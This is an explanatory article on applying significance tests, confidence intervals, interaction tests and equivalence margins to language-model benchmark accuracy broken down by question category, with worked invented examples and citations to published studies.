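# Significance testing of language-model accuracy across question categories: hypotheses, thresholds and multiple comparisons

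## What does a significance test say about a benchmark score?

A language-model benchmark is a shared set of questions or tasks, with a method for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare models. Results are usually summarized as accuracy, the percentage of questions a model gets right. Many benchmarks also divide their questions into categories, which can be defined by subject, format, language, difficulty or source. For example, MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions, covers subjects including virology, calculus and jurisprudence. Papers often report accuracy by category and conclude, for instance, that a model is weaker in law than in history, or that one model is better than another in physics. Significance testing is the standard statistical method for checking whether chance alone could easily have produced such a gap.

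In an invented example, a benchmark has 600 questions, 100 in each of six categories. Model A gets 78 right in history, 64 in law, 70 in biology, 72 in physics, 75 in economics and 61 in philosophy, for a total of 420 and a mean of 70%. Its lowest scores are in law and philosophy. With a different hundred law questions, it would probably have scored differently in law, and might well have scored 70, so the 64 may not reflect a real weakness.

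### Where the error in a score comes from

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) assumes that a benchmark's questions are a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions. Anthropic's plain-language summary of the paper, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), calls this population a "question universe". The quantity of interest is the model's true accuracy, which is its average score over the whole population. The observed 64% in law is only an estimate of the true accuracy, and the difference between the two is sampling error.

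Miller splits a model's score on each question into two parts. One is the average score the model would get if someone put the same question to it over and over. The other is the chance deviation on the occasion when the benchmark was run. Write x for the first part and σ² for the variance of the second. With n independent questions and one answer to each, the variance of the overall score is

(variance of x across questions + average σ²) / n

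The first term reflects chance in the choice of questions. The second reflects randomness in the answers, which is substantial for many models. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post on the website of the machine-learning conference ICLR, attributes such variation to sampling methods, hardware and the evaluation procedure, among other things.

Sometimes only the questions in the benchmark matter, as when a firm has a fixed list of 100 legal queries to answer. The choice of questions then adds no error, so the first term is zero and only the randomness in the answers remains. If model A gives the same answers on every run, its accuracy on the list is exactly 64% and no significance test is needed.

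How much this changes the arithmetic depends on the model. In one of Miller's examples the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance of x is then 1/12 and the average σ² is 1/6, so the answers contribute twice as much variance as the choice of questions. On 100 questions the typical error would be 5.0 points if the aim is to learn about the population, and 4.1 points if only the listed questions count. (Points here and below are percentage points.)

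But claims about a category nearly always extend beyond the questions tested. Saying that a model is "weaker in law", for example, is a claim about law questions in general, not just the hundred in the test. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described this problem as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", in which researchers test people on a particular set of words or sentences and then generalise to language as a whole without allowing for the quirks of the set. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) applies the same criticism to GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of school mathematics problems whose results are disputed.

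The population assumption is an idealisation. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks between 2018 and 2024. Only 17.1% of the articles used random sampling to pick questions, and 7.0% used it alone. Another 12.3% relied entirely on datasets that were easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on AIME is a poor guide to how it would do with larger numbers. The standard error doesn't correct for this kind of bias, because it measures how much scores would vary from one random sample to the next, and an unrepresentative source of questions biases every sample in the same direction.

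### The standard error of one score

When every answer counts as either 0 or 1, the two terms in Miller's formula always add up to p(1 − p), where p is the true accuracy. The standard error, which is the typical distance between an observed score and the true accuracy, is therefore

√(p(1 − p) / n)

with the observed accuracy standing in for the unknown p. For law this is √(0.64 × 0.36 / 100) = 0.048, or 4.8 points. A 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, so from roughly 55 to 73. The 95% describes the procedure: if researchers drew many fresh sets of law questions and computed an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true accuracy.

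| Category | Correct | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 78 of 100 | 4.1 | 70 to 86 |
| Law | 64 of 100 | 4.8 | 55 to 73 |
| Biology | 70 of 100 | 4.6 | 61 to 79 |
| Physics | 72 of 100 | 4.5 | 63 to 81 |
| Economics | 75 of 100 | 4.3 | 67 to 83 |
| Philosophy | 61 of 100 | 4.9 | 51 to 71 |
| All questions | 420 of 600 | 1.9 | 66 to 74 |

The overall score is much more precise than any category score because it rests on six times as many questions. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. The formula assumes that the questions are independent, which is false when, for instance, several concern the same passage of text.

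The factor 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem (CLT), the result that averages of many independent scores approximately follow a bell curve. The approximation can be bad when there are few questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that it works for benchmarks with thousands of examples but usually understates the uncertainty of small, specialised ones, often dramatically. A category of 100 questions is small enough for their concern to apply. For law, an alternative from 1927 called the Wilson interval runs from 54 to 73, almost the same as before. Chandrahas (2026) includes this method in *evalci*, a software library for comparing evaluation results. The two methods differ more for scores near 0 or 100. If model A had answered all 100 law questions correctly, the simple formula would give a standard error of zero, implying no uncertainty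 about its accuracy, while the Wilson interval would run from 96 to 100.

### Null hypothesis, p-value and the two kinds of error

An interval gives a range of plausible values, while a significance test checks one particular statement. Suppose that the developer of model A had advertised, before anyone ran the benchmark, that the model answers 70% of law questions correctly. The null hypothesis is the statement that a test tries to reject, usually that some difference in true accuracy is zero. Here it is that model A's true accuracy in law does not differ from the advertised 70%. (Comparing law with the model's other categories requires a different null hypothesis, because those scores have sampling error too.)

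The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if the null hypothesis and the test's assumptions hold. Model A scored 64 out of 100, six below 70. If its true accuracy were 70%, it would score 64 or less, or 76 or more, on about 23% of random sets of 100 questions, so p is 0.23. A shortfall of six questions is not unusual for a model with a true accuracy of 70%.

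The analyst chooses a threshold in advance, called alpha, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below it. Alpha is usually 0.05, but this is a convention with no special mathematical basis. With 100 questions and an alpha of 0.05, the analyst would reject the advertised figure if model A scored 60 or less, or 80 or more. At a score of 64, the analyst would not reject it, but the figure could still be wrong, because the interval from 55 to 73 contains 60 as well as 70.

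Such a decision can go wrong in two ways. A false positive occurs when the test rejects a null hypothesis that is true. For example, model A may have a true accuracy of 70% but score 59 on an unlucky set of questions. Alpha caps how often this happens. In the law example the rate is 3.7% rather than 5%, because the number of correct answers is always whole and no cut-off gives a rate of exactly 5%.

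A false negative is the failure to reject a null hypothesis that is false. If the true accuracy in law is 64%, the developer's figure is six points too high, but a test on 100 questions will miss the difference about 77% of the time. The test's power, the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when a true difference of a stated size exists, is only 23%. If the true accuracy were 55%, fifteen points below the developer's figure, power would rise to about 87%.

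The p-value of 0.23 is calculated by assuming that the advertised figure is right, so it can't be the probability that the figure is right. The probability that a null hypothesis is true after a test also depends on how likely it was before the test, and on the test's power. For example, 1,000 models might all be advertised at 70% in law, when 900 have that accuracy and 100 have a true accuracy of 64%. The same test would reject the advertised figure for about 34 of the 900, because they scored unusually low or high by chance, and for about 23 of the 100. About three in five rejections would then be false, even though alpha is 5%.

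A p-value also does not measure the size of a difference. A score six points below 70% on 100 questions gives a p-value of 0.23, while a score one point below 70% on 10,000 questions gives about 0.03. The smaller gap has the smaller p-value because it is based on far more questions. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, demonstrated the reverse case with a contrived experiment. They replaced one sentence in the output of a Japanese-to-English translation system with the same token repeated 10,000 times. The system's BLEU score, an automatic measure of how closely a translation matches a reference, fell from 25.5 to 18.7. The difference was not statistically significant, because all of it came from one sentence, although most readers would take a drop of that size as decisive.

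### How often papers test their differences

Chandrahas describes the dominant practice as reporting one accuracy figure per model and declaring the higher one better, without checking whether the gap could be noise. The complaint predates today's models. In 2018, Rotem Dror and colleagues surveyed papers from ACL and TACL, two leading venues in language processing, and found that researchers routinely ignored or misapplied significance testing. Marie and colleagues later reviewed 769 machine translation papers from 2010 to 2020 by hand. Testing peaked in 2011, when 65.0% of papers included significance tests of their score differences, and fell sharply from 2016 on.

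The decline seems to have continued into the era of large language models. Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, found that the share of text-generation papers using statistical inference fell from 32.6% in 2022 to 28.0% in 2024, while the share evaluating without it rose from 57.3% to 61.5%. A larger survey by de Wynter (2024), in *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research*, covered more than 2,000 works released between 2020 and mid-2024. Of these, 57% claimed state-of-the-art results. Only a quarter of the papers making that claim backed it with statistical tests, a lower rate than among the other papers. A 2021 survey had found a rate of 23%. De Wynter used GPT-4o to label the papers and checked samples by hand, with average agreement of about 92%, so the percentages are approximate.

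Papers that introduce benchmarks often omit measures of uncertainty too. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024), in *BetterBench*, assessed 24 benchmarks, 16 of them for large general-purpose models, and found that 14 had neither repeated runs of the same model nor a report of significance or uncertainty. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 16.0% of the 445 articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

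The most recent count looks more encouraging, but its criterion is generous. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, audited the literature on benchmarks in which one language model grades another's answers, starting from 628 papers, and found that between 46% and 67% reported uncertainty of any kind. Fewer than one paper in four stated whether the evaluation had been run more than once. These surveys cover different kinds of paper and count different things, so their percentages do not form a single trend. Only the year-by-year figures within one survey can show a decline.

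Without a significance test, a chance difference in scores can be mistaken for an improvement. Długosz and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Vaugrante and colleagues re-evaluated several advanced prompting techniques and mostly found no significant difference from the simple baselines these techniques were supposed to beat.

*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) reproduces a conference checklist that includes a question on whether the paper reports error bars or other suitable information about statistical significance. The checklist's guidance requires this only for experiments "that support the main claims of the paper", so an author whose main claim concerns overall accuracy can truthfully answer yes and still publish a table of category scores without error bars.

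## Which hypothesis does a comparison across question categories test?

A table of scores by category can help answer several questions, each with its own null hypothesis. Suppose that model B takes the invented benchmark too, and gets 74 law questions right to model A's 64, and 80 history questions right to A's 78. We could ask whether A is worse at law than at history, whether B is better than A at law, or whether B's lead is bigger in law than in history. A significant result for one of these comparisons doesn't settle the others.

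### Five null hypotheses

Write p(A, law) for model A's true accuracy in law, and likewise for other models and categories.

| Question | Null hypothesis | Observed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Is one model equally accurate in two categories? | p(A, law) = p(A, history) | 64 and 78, a gap of 14 points |
| Is one model equally accurate in all categories? | p(A, history) = p(A, law) = … = p(A, philosophy) | six scores from 61 to 78 |
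| Are two models equally accurate in one category? | p(A, law) = p(B, law) | 64 and 74, a gap of 10 points |
| Is the gap between two models the same in two categories? | p(B, law) − p(A, law) = p(B, history) − p(A, history) | gaps of 10 and 2 points |
| Are models in general equally accurate in two categories? | average over models m of p(m, history) − p(m, law) = 0 | drops of 14 points (A) and 6 (B) |

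Comparing model A's scores in law and history involves two separate sets of questions, each with its own sampling error. Comparing two models in one category is a paired comparison, because both models answer the same questions. This difference matters for the choice of statistical method, as Sutariya and Petersen (2025) point out in *meval*, a paper on a software toolbox for comparing a model's performance across subgroups.

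A single test of whether A's accuracy is the same in all six categories is an omnibus test. Its alternative hypothesis is only that at least two categories differ. Rejecting the null hypothesis therefore supports the claim that A's accuracy varies by subject, but not that A is weak in philosophy.

Whether B's lead is bigger in law than in history depends on a difference of differences, which statisticians call an interaction. Here B leads by 10 points in law and 2 in history, so the interaction is 10 − 2 = 8 points. Subtracting within each model first gives the same result, since A drops 14 points from history to law and B drops 6, and 14 − 6 = 8.

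The claim that language models in general find law harder than history is about a population of models, from which the tested models are treated as a sample. The null hypothesis can be that the average drop in accuracy from history to law is zero, as in the table, or that a model's accuracy is as likely to rise as to drop. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a benchmark on national security and public safety, separates such general claims from claims about individual models. For each of 14 models, it estimates how the effect of switching language differs between tasks with an American context and tasks with a Korean one. The estimate was positive for 10 models. If positive and negative estimates were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur 18% of the time, so the evidence for a general effect is weak, even though some individual models show one.

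With only a few models, one unusual model can also produce the average result. *PILAPS* (2026) is a bilingual benchmark of pragmatic inference, which means working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. It found that the effect of the test language depended on where a model was developed. It repeated the analysis six times, leaving out a different model each time, and the effect stayed positive and significant in all six.

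### Why "significant in law, not significant in history" isn't enough

B's 10-point lead in law has a p-value of 0.041 in a paired test, below the usual threshold of 0.05, while its 2-point lead in history has a p-value of 0.79. These results don't show that B's advantage is specific to law, or even larger there, because neither test compares law with history. A direct comparison tests the difference of differences, which is 8 points, with a standard error of 5.7 points and a p-value of 0.16. The 95% interval runs from about −3 to 19 points, so B's true lead could be much larger in law than in history, or slightly smaller.

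Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern described this mistake in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006). Gelman had given an example in a 2005 blog post with nearly the same title. One experiment yields an estimate of 25 with a standard error of 10, and another yields 10 with the same standard error. The first estimate is 2.5 standard errors from zero (p = 0.012) and the second only 1 (p = 0.32). The difference between them is 15, but its standard error is √(10² + 10²) = 14.1 because both estimates are uncertain, so it is only about 1.1 standard errors from zero.

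The problem goes beyond the arbitrary 0.05 threshold. In *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman notes that two runs of the same experiment can easily give p-values of 0.2 and 0.005. These correspond to estimates 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero, and the difference between the estimates is again about 1.1 times its own standard error.

Separate tests can also miss a real interaction. The methods article *Are differences between groups different at different occasions?* gives an example of two groups tested on two occasions. Neither difference between the groups is significant (p = 0.908 and p = 0.174), yet in a plot of the data the gap appears to change between the occasions. In the article's other example, only the first difference is significant (p = 0.037 and p = 0.116), yet the gap in the plot appears not to change.

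Separate tests are even less reliable as a comparison when the categories differ in size. *Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience* points out that equal effects can then differ in significance. If one model leads another by six points in two categories, and the models disagree on a fifth of the questions in each, the p-value is 0.26 for a category of 100 questions and below 0.0001 for one of 1,000.

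The mistake is common in other fields. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* (Olivier, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 articles whose titles announced an effect that differed between males and females. In 111 of them, the researchers had tested each sex separately and treated the difference in significance as a sex difference. Only 48 articles had appropriate statistical evidence for the claim in their title, and 18 reported an interaction test that contradicted the claim. *Venn Diagrams May Indicate Erroneous Statistical Reasoning in Transcriptomics* describes the same mistake in studies of gene activity.

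It has also affected published research on language models. In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (2024), Catherine Arnett and Benjamin Bergen compared agglutinative languages, such as Finnish and Turkish, with fusional ones, such as Spanish and German. Agglutinative languages build long words from many parts, each usually with one grammatical meaning, while a single ending in a fusional language can carry several. Earlier analyses in the paper had found that models did worse on agglutinative languages. Arnett and Bergen then examined models whose training data had been scaled up for languages that need more bytes to write the same content. Average perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 143.62 for agglutinative languages and 132.63 for fusional ones, with a reported p-value of 0.077. (The t statistic printed beside it, 1.180,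 would give about 0.24, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint.) They concluded that the gap had disappeared and that differences in the amount of data explained it.

Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, object that this is "a difference of hypothesis tests rather than a hypothesis test of a difference". The relevant null hypothesis is that the gap was the same before and after the adjustment. Testing it means subtracting one gap from the other and dividing by a standard error that includes the uncertainty in all four averages. Under the original design, a tiny reduction in the gap could count as a full explanation if it moved the p-value from just below 0.05 to just above it. A direct test would not have been enough to support the conclusion, because the two sets of analyses also used different languages,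 vocabulary sizes and training data.

*Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (Hsu and Lu, 2026) reports both kinds of analysis on the same data. Four models attempted 18 customer-service tasks under several conditions. In one, a single known participant held all the service information and tools. In another, the model had to discover which of six participants held what. No pair of models differed significantly in the first condition, but five of the six pairs did in the second. A direct test of the differences of differences supported a wider gap for only three of those five pairs, each consisting of gpt-5.2 and a later model.

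Estimates sometimes look different even though a direct test of the difference is not significant. In *PILAPS*, the interaction between a model's origin and the test language was 0.72 in one setting and 0.46 in each of two others, but the test for variation across settings was not significant.

### One-sided and two-sided alternatives

The p-values for B's leads are two-sided, so they include extreme results in either direction. The alternative hypothesis in law is p(A, law) ≠ p(B, law). A one-sided test replaces it with p(B, law) > p(A, law) and counts only results in B's favour. This roughly halves the p-value if the scores fall in the predicted direction. The p-value for B's lead in law would drop from 0.041 to 0.021, and the p-value for the difference of differences from 0.16 to 0.08.

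That makes one-sided tests attractive, but they are legitimate only if the analyst has a reason, independent of the scores, to care about just one direction. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) have such a reason in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, where they test whether compressing a model has reduced its accuracy. If γ is the original model's accuracy and β the compressed model's, the null hypothesis is β = γ and the alternative is β < γ. An engineer deciding whether to reject the compressed model doesn't need evidence that it improved. A compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.79 points lower than the original across several datasets, with a one-sided p-value of 0.000017.

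Poelman and colleagues also argue for a one-sided test in the morphology case, because the hypothesis was that scaling the data would reduce the gap. In a two-sided test of the remaining gap, a large reversal, with agglutinative languages now easier, would count as evidence that the gap had survived.

Most claims about categories have no such justification. If an analyst sees that B is ahead in law and then tests only whether B is better, an alpha of 0.05 gives a false positive rate of about 10%, because the analyst would have tested only whether A is better if A had been ahead. Predicting the direction in advance avoids this problem, as when a developer trains a model on legal texts and expects it to improve in law. Even then, a two-sided test is the right choice if the developer would report a large drop as a finding.

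### Margins instead of zero

A p-value of 0.79 for history doesn't show that A and B are equally good at history. The 90% interval for B's lead there runs from about −4 to 8 points. To support a claim of no important difference, the analyst has to turn the null hypothesis around and say how big a difference would matter. An equivalence test does this with a margin, m, and two null hypotheses, written here in the form that *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) uses:

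p(B, history) − p(A, history) ≤ −m

p(B, history) − p(A, history) ≥ m

The analyst tests each hypothesis with a one-sided test and claims equivalence only after rejecting both. This procedure is called TOST (two one-sided tests). At an alpha of 0.05, it is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −m and m. In history, A and B are equivalent with a margin of 10 points but not with a margin of 5, because B could be as much as 8 points better.

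A non-inferiority test tests only the first of these null hypotheses. It suits a firm that wants to replace A with B and needs to know that B isn't worse by more than the margin. The lower end of the interval is above −5, so B passes the test in history with a margin of 5 points, even though the two models are not equivalent at that margin.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, checked 16 eligible claims that a compressed model matches the original against this standard. The claims came from papers, model cards and software documentation, and none had a numerical margin stated in advance. Testing such a claim can take a lot of data. In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of a model scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 mathematics problems, but on 9.1% of the problems only the first was right, and on 8.5% only the second was. At that rate of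 disagreement, an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points needs 2,730 problems for 80% power, even if the true difference is zero. Halving the margin quadruples that number. By the same formula, two models that disagree on 14% of 100 questions would need a margin of about 9 points.

A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *NOLLI*, wrote logic puzzles in matched English and Korean versions and set a margin of 10 points beforehand. The gap between the languages ranged from −2.7 to +5.0 points across 12 models, and they concluded that accuracy was equivalent. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the largest gap, solving 49.5% of 2,400 puzzles in English and 44.5% of 2,400 in Korean. That gap is about 3.5 standard errors from zero, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Under the 10-point margin, a real loss of 5 points counts as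 negligible, but whether it is negligible in practice depends on the use.

An equivalence margin has to be smaller than any difference that would change the conclusion. *The Deterministic Horizon* reports equivalence within 5 points for one comparison, but states that 5 points is also its threshold for a competing explanation. The test therefore couldn't exclude an effect at that threshold.

### Weaker than what?

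A researcher who says that model A is weak in law has to choose a reference group. A's law score is 14 points lower than its history score, 7.2 points lower than its score on the other five categories together (356 of 500 questions, or 71.2%), and 6 points lower than its overall score of 70%. The last gap is the smallest partly because the overall score includes the law questions. These comparisons concern different null hypotheses, so readers of a paper that reports only "weaker in law" have to guess which one was tested.

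A specific category makes a good reference when there was a reason to choose it in advance. Picking history after seeing that it had the highest score exaggerates the gap. Using all remaining questions as the reference avoids that choice, but the result then depends on what else the benchmark contains. Adding a large set of easy geography questions would make A look weaker in law without changing any of its law answers.

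The choice becomes harder when two attributes define a group. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) defines a group's complement as everything outside the group. Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox instead includes only cases that differ from the group on every defining attribute. For "female and under 25", the complement is then "not female and 25 or over", so the comparison leaves out two of the four groups, women of 25 or over and men under 25.

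They chose this definition partly to limit the number of tests. Six categories have 15 possible pairs but only six comparisons of a category with its complement, and the number of pairs grows much faster when several attributes are combined. The definition also avoids overlapping comparisons, such as women against young women. For a single attribute, such as the subject of a question, the two definitions agree.

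With two attributes, the definition of the complement can change both the size of a gap and its meaning. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of multiple-choice and open-ended questions, half of each in law, and a model gets 80% of the multiple-choice questions and 60% of the open-ended ones right in every subject. The meval complement of open-ended law questions is multiple-choice questions outside law, so the gap is 20 points. Compared with all remaining questions, where the average is 73.3%, the gap is 13.3 points. Both gaps come entirely from question format. Testing whether open-ended questions are especially hard for the model in law requires a difference of differences, which is zero here because the model scores 20 points lower on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones both inside and outside law.

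### Points or odds

A difference of differences also depends on the scale used to measure accuracy. Suppose one model scores 90% in history and 50% in law, and another scores 95% and 55%. The gap is 5 points in both categories, so the difference of differences is zero in percentage points. The gaps are unequal when measured by the odds of a right answer, p/(1 − p). The odds rise from 9 to 19 in history, a ratio of 2.1, and from 1 to 1.22 in law, a ratio of 1.2. The better model makes half as many errors as the other in history and a tenth fewer in law.

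The two scales can even give opposite answers about which category has the larger lead. If the better model scored 60% in law instead of 55%, its lead would be larger in law when measured in percentage points (10 against 5) but larger in history when measured by the odds ratio (2.1 against 1.5).

Statistical models of test scores often use the logarithm of the odds. One example is the Rasch model, which Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, take as their starting point:

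log(p / (1 − p)) = overall performance of the language model + easiness of the question

Under this formula, a language model with higher overall performance has the same advantage in log-odds on every question, so there is no interaction on that scale. There is an interaction in percentage points, because an advantage that raises accuracy from 90% to 95% on easy questions raises it from 50% to 68% on harder ones. The two gains differ by 13 points.

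The right scale depends on the claim, and the analyst should choose it before looking at the results. Percentage points suit a user who wants to know how many more questions a model will get right. Log-odds are better for comparing categories of very different difficulty, because scores near 100% leave little room for a lead in points. Hsu and Lu checked for this ceiling effect by removing every task that all four models solved or all four failed. The counts of significantly different pairs stayed the same, at zero and five.

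If one model is truly more accurate than another in one category and less accurate in a second, that reversal holds whether the difference is measured in percentage points or in odds. Luo and colleagues give an example in which two 70-billion-parameter models differ by only seven correct answers out of 5,761 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. One model scores higher on questions about adjective order, and the other scores higher on logical deduction.

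### What a rejected null hypothesis leaves open

If a test shows that A's true accuracy is lower in law than in history, the law questions may just be harder. B also does worse in law, by 6 points, which suggests that at least part of A's 14-point drop may come from the questions. The difference of differences removes difficulty that affects both models, but only if that difficulty lowers both models' accuracy by the same amount on the chosen scale. Part of the dispute over GSM-Symbolic is similarly about whether the rewritten problems contain larger numbers than the originals.

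Answer format can produce a gap as well. A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest will average 62.5% on questions with four options and about 50% on open-ended ones. The position of the correct option can also matter. Luo and colleagues compared two versions of the Mistral 7B model on 250 questions about humorous changes to names, and their totals differed by only four correct answers. But the first version scored about 30 points higher than the second when the correct answer was A, and about 35 points lower when it was C. If the correct answer is A more often in one category than another, the first version would seem stronger in that category.

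The scoring software is another possible cause. Singh changed only the rule that extracts a final answer from a model's text, and the model's accuracy on the same mathematics problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. A rule that works well for numbers and badly for legal terms would lower every law score. Errors in the answer key would also lower law scores. If a tenth of the law answers are wrong, a model that knows the law perfectly will score about 90%. Hsu and Lu found after their first batch of runs that 8 of their 18 task descriptions didn't match the original tasks, and they had to repeat 384 trials.

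Exposure to the questions in training is harder to check. History questions may have appeared on more websites than law questions, and a model that has seen some of the history questions with their answers can score higher without knowing more history. Choi and colleagues cite this risk as a reason to generate new puzzles with a program.

Medical studies of subgroups have found similar problems. Sutariya and Petersen found significant differences in a model's accuracy at classifying skin lesions across groups of patients, but the differences seemed to mainly reflect how common malignant lesions were in each group. A measure that doesn't depend on that frequency showed no significant differences. Bissoto and colleagues note that gaps in how well models read men's and women's chest X-rays often come from related factors, such as tubes visible in the image.

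A matched design can rule out some of these explanations. Choi and colleagues generated the English and Korean versions of their translated puzzles with the same program and settings, so the versions differ in language but not in the underlying puzzle or the form of the answer. Other puzzles in NOLLI, such as naming a relative by the correct Korean kinship term, have no English counterpart. Choi and colleagues compare each model's scores on these puzzles with its score on the Korean versions of the translated ones, but only descriptively, because the two sets also differ in task type, range of possible answers and text length.

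## Which test fits the comparison, and how is it computed?

The choice of test depends mainly on whether the scores come from the same questions. A and B answer the same law questions, so an unusually hard set would lower both of their law scores. A's history score comes from different questions, and the difficulty of those questions doesn't affect its law score. Every test in the table assumes that the questions are independent of one another and that each model answers each question once.

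| Comparison | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A in history and in law | Two-proportion z-test | z = 2.18, p = 0.029 |
| A in history and in law | Fisher's exact test | p = 0.042 |
| A in all six categories | Chi-squared test | χ² = 10.0, p = 0.075 |
| A and B in law | McNemar's exact test | p = 0.041 |
| B's lead in law and in history | z-test of the difference of differences | z = 1.39, p = 0.16 |

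### Two categories, one model

Under the null hypothesis, A has the same true accuracy in history and law. The best estimate of that shared accuracy is the score on both categories together, 142 of 200, or 71%. The two-proportion z-test uses it to work out the standard error of the gap, and then divides the gap by the result:

√(0.71 × 0.29 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 0.064

z = (0.78 − 0.64) / 0.064 = 2.18

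On a bell curve, a value at least this far from zero in either direction has a probability of 0.029.

A confidence interval has to allow for gaps other than zero, so it uses each score's own standard error instead of one based on the shared accuracy. The two standard errors are 4.1 and 4.8 points. The formula Miller gives for two scores from separate samples of questions combines them as √(4.1² + 4.8²) = 6.3 points. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 2 to 26 points.

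Two categories' scores can differ significantly even when their own intervals overlap, so checking for overlap is a poor substitute for testing the gap. The interval for history runs from 70 to 86 and the one for law from 55 to 73, yet the gap is significant. The two margins of error add up to 17.5 points, but the margin for the gap is only 12.4, because both scores are unlikely to be far off in opposite directions at once.

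Fisher's exact test does without the bell curve. It takes the total of 142 right answers as given and looks at how they could be split between the categories. If the category made no difference, every way of distributing 142 right answers over 200 questions would be equally likely. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, the probability of exactly k right answers in history is

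C(100, k) × C(100, 142 − k) / C(200, 142)

The two-sided p-value is the sum of these probabilities over every split that is no more likely than the observed one. Here those splits are 78–64, 64–78 and all more lopsided ones, and their probabilities add up to 0.042. The same rule appears in *PyHLA*, a paper on software for linking gene variants to diseases.

Fisher's p-value is larger than 0.029 because only some gaps are possible. With the total fixed at 142 right answers, moving one from law to history changes the gap by two, so the gap can be 12 or 14 but not 13. The splits with a gap of exactly 14 have a combined probability of 0.023. Fisher's test includes all of it, while the smooth curve of the z-test in effect includes only about half. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) describes a compromise, the mid-p-value, which includes only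 half of the probability of the observed result. For history and law it is 0.031, close to the z-test's p-value.

This coarseness makes Fisher's test conservative. At an alpha of 0.05 and a total of 142, it rejects the null hypothesis only for gaps of 14 or more, since a gap of 12 has a p-value of 0.086, so the false positive rate is 4.2% rather than 5%. *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables* argues that taking the total as given, as Fisher did, is justified because it loses almost no information, but that the resulting p-value is too conservative. With 100 questions per category and scores around 70%, either test is reasonable if the analyst picks one in advance. With 20 questions, or scores near 100%, the bell curve can fit badly, and Fisher's test or its mid-p version is safer.

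The loss of power matters more as categories shrink. *PriorProof* (2026), which introduces a measure of how novel a formal proof's technique is, sorts 76 pairs of proofs into four groups of 19. The measure is correct on 16 of 19 pairs in one group and 11 of 19 in another (84% against 58%). Fisher's test gives p = 0.15 for this 26-point gap.

### All six categories at once

The chi-squared test compares the observed counts with those expected if all six categories had the same true accuracy. Model A got 420 of 600 questions right, so the expected counts in each category are 70 right and 30 wrong. The statistic adds up the squared deviations, each divided by its expected count:

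χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

In history, A has 8 more right answers than expected and 8 fewer wrong ones, which contributes 64/70 + 64/30 = 3.05 to the statistic. Philosophy contributes 3.86, law 1.71, economics 1.19, physics 0.19 and biology 0, for a total of 10.0. The six deviations must sum to zero, so only five can vary freely and the statistic has five degrees of freedom. By chance alone, it would average 5 and reach 10.0 or more with a probability of 0.075. The total is below the 11.07 needed to reject the null hypothesis at an alpha of 0.05.

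The omnibus chi-squared test doesn't reject the hypothesis that A is equally good at all six subjects, even though pairwise tests give p = 0.029 for history and law, and p = 0.009 for history and philosophy. One reason is that six categories make 15 pairs. Even if A had the same true accuracy in every category, at least one pair would have a p-value of 0.05 or less about 37% of the time. The chi-squared test allows for this, unlike a test of a single pair.

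The other reason is that the omnibus test looks for every possible pattern of differences, which reduces its power when only two categories differ. Suppose A's true accuracy is 78% in history, 64% in law and 71% in the other four. A test of history against law then has 59% power, while the chi-squared test has only about a third, because the other four categories add random variation but no real differences. An analyst who planned from the start to compare history with law can therefore rely on that test, whatever the omnibus result.

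*DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali et al., 2026) treats languages as the categories and uses the Friedman test, a rank-based omnibus test, to examine whether seven open-weight models do equally well in all of them. For each benchmark, the test ranks the languages from worst to best by each model's score. If language made no difference, each model's ranking would be random, and the languages would have similar average ranks. The test rejected the hypothesis of no difference on all 15 benchmarks in the results table (the text counts 18). Agreement between the models' rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.31 on XCOPA, a test of commonsense reasoning, to 0.91 on a version of MMLU in Indian languages written in the Latin alphabet.

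The p-values in that table correspond to six degrees of freedom on every benchmark, the number of models minus one, but the test calls for the number of languages minus one. With the correct number, the p-value for XCOPA rises from about 0.001 to 0.017 and all the others stay below 0.0001, so the conclusion still holds.

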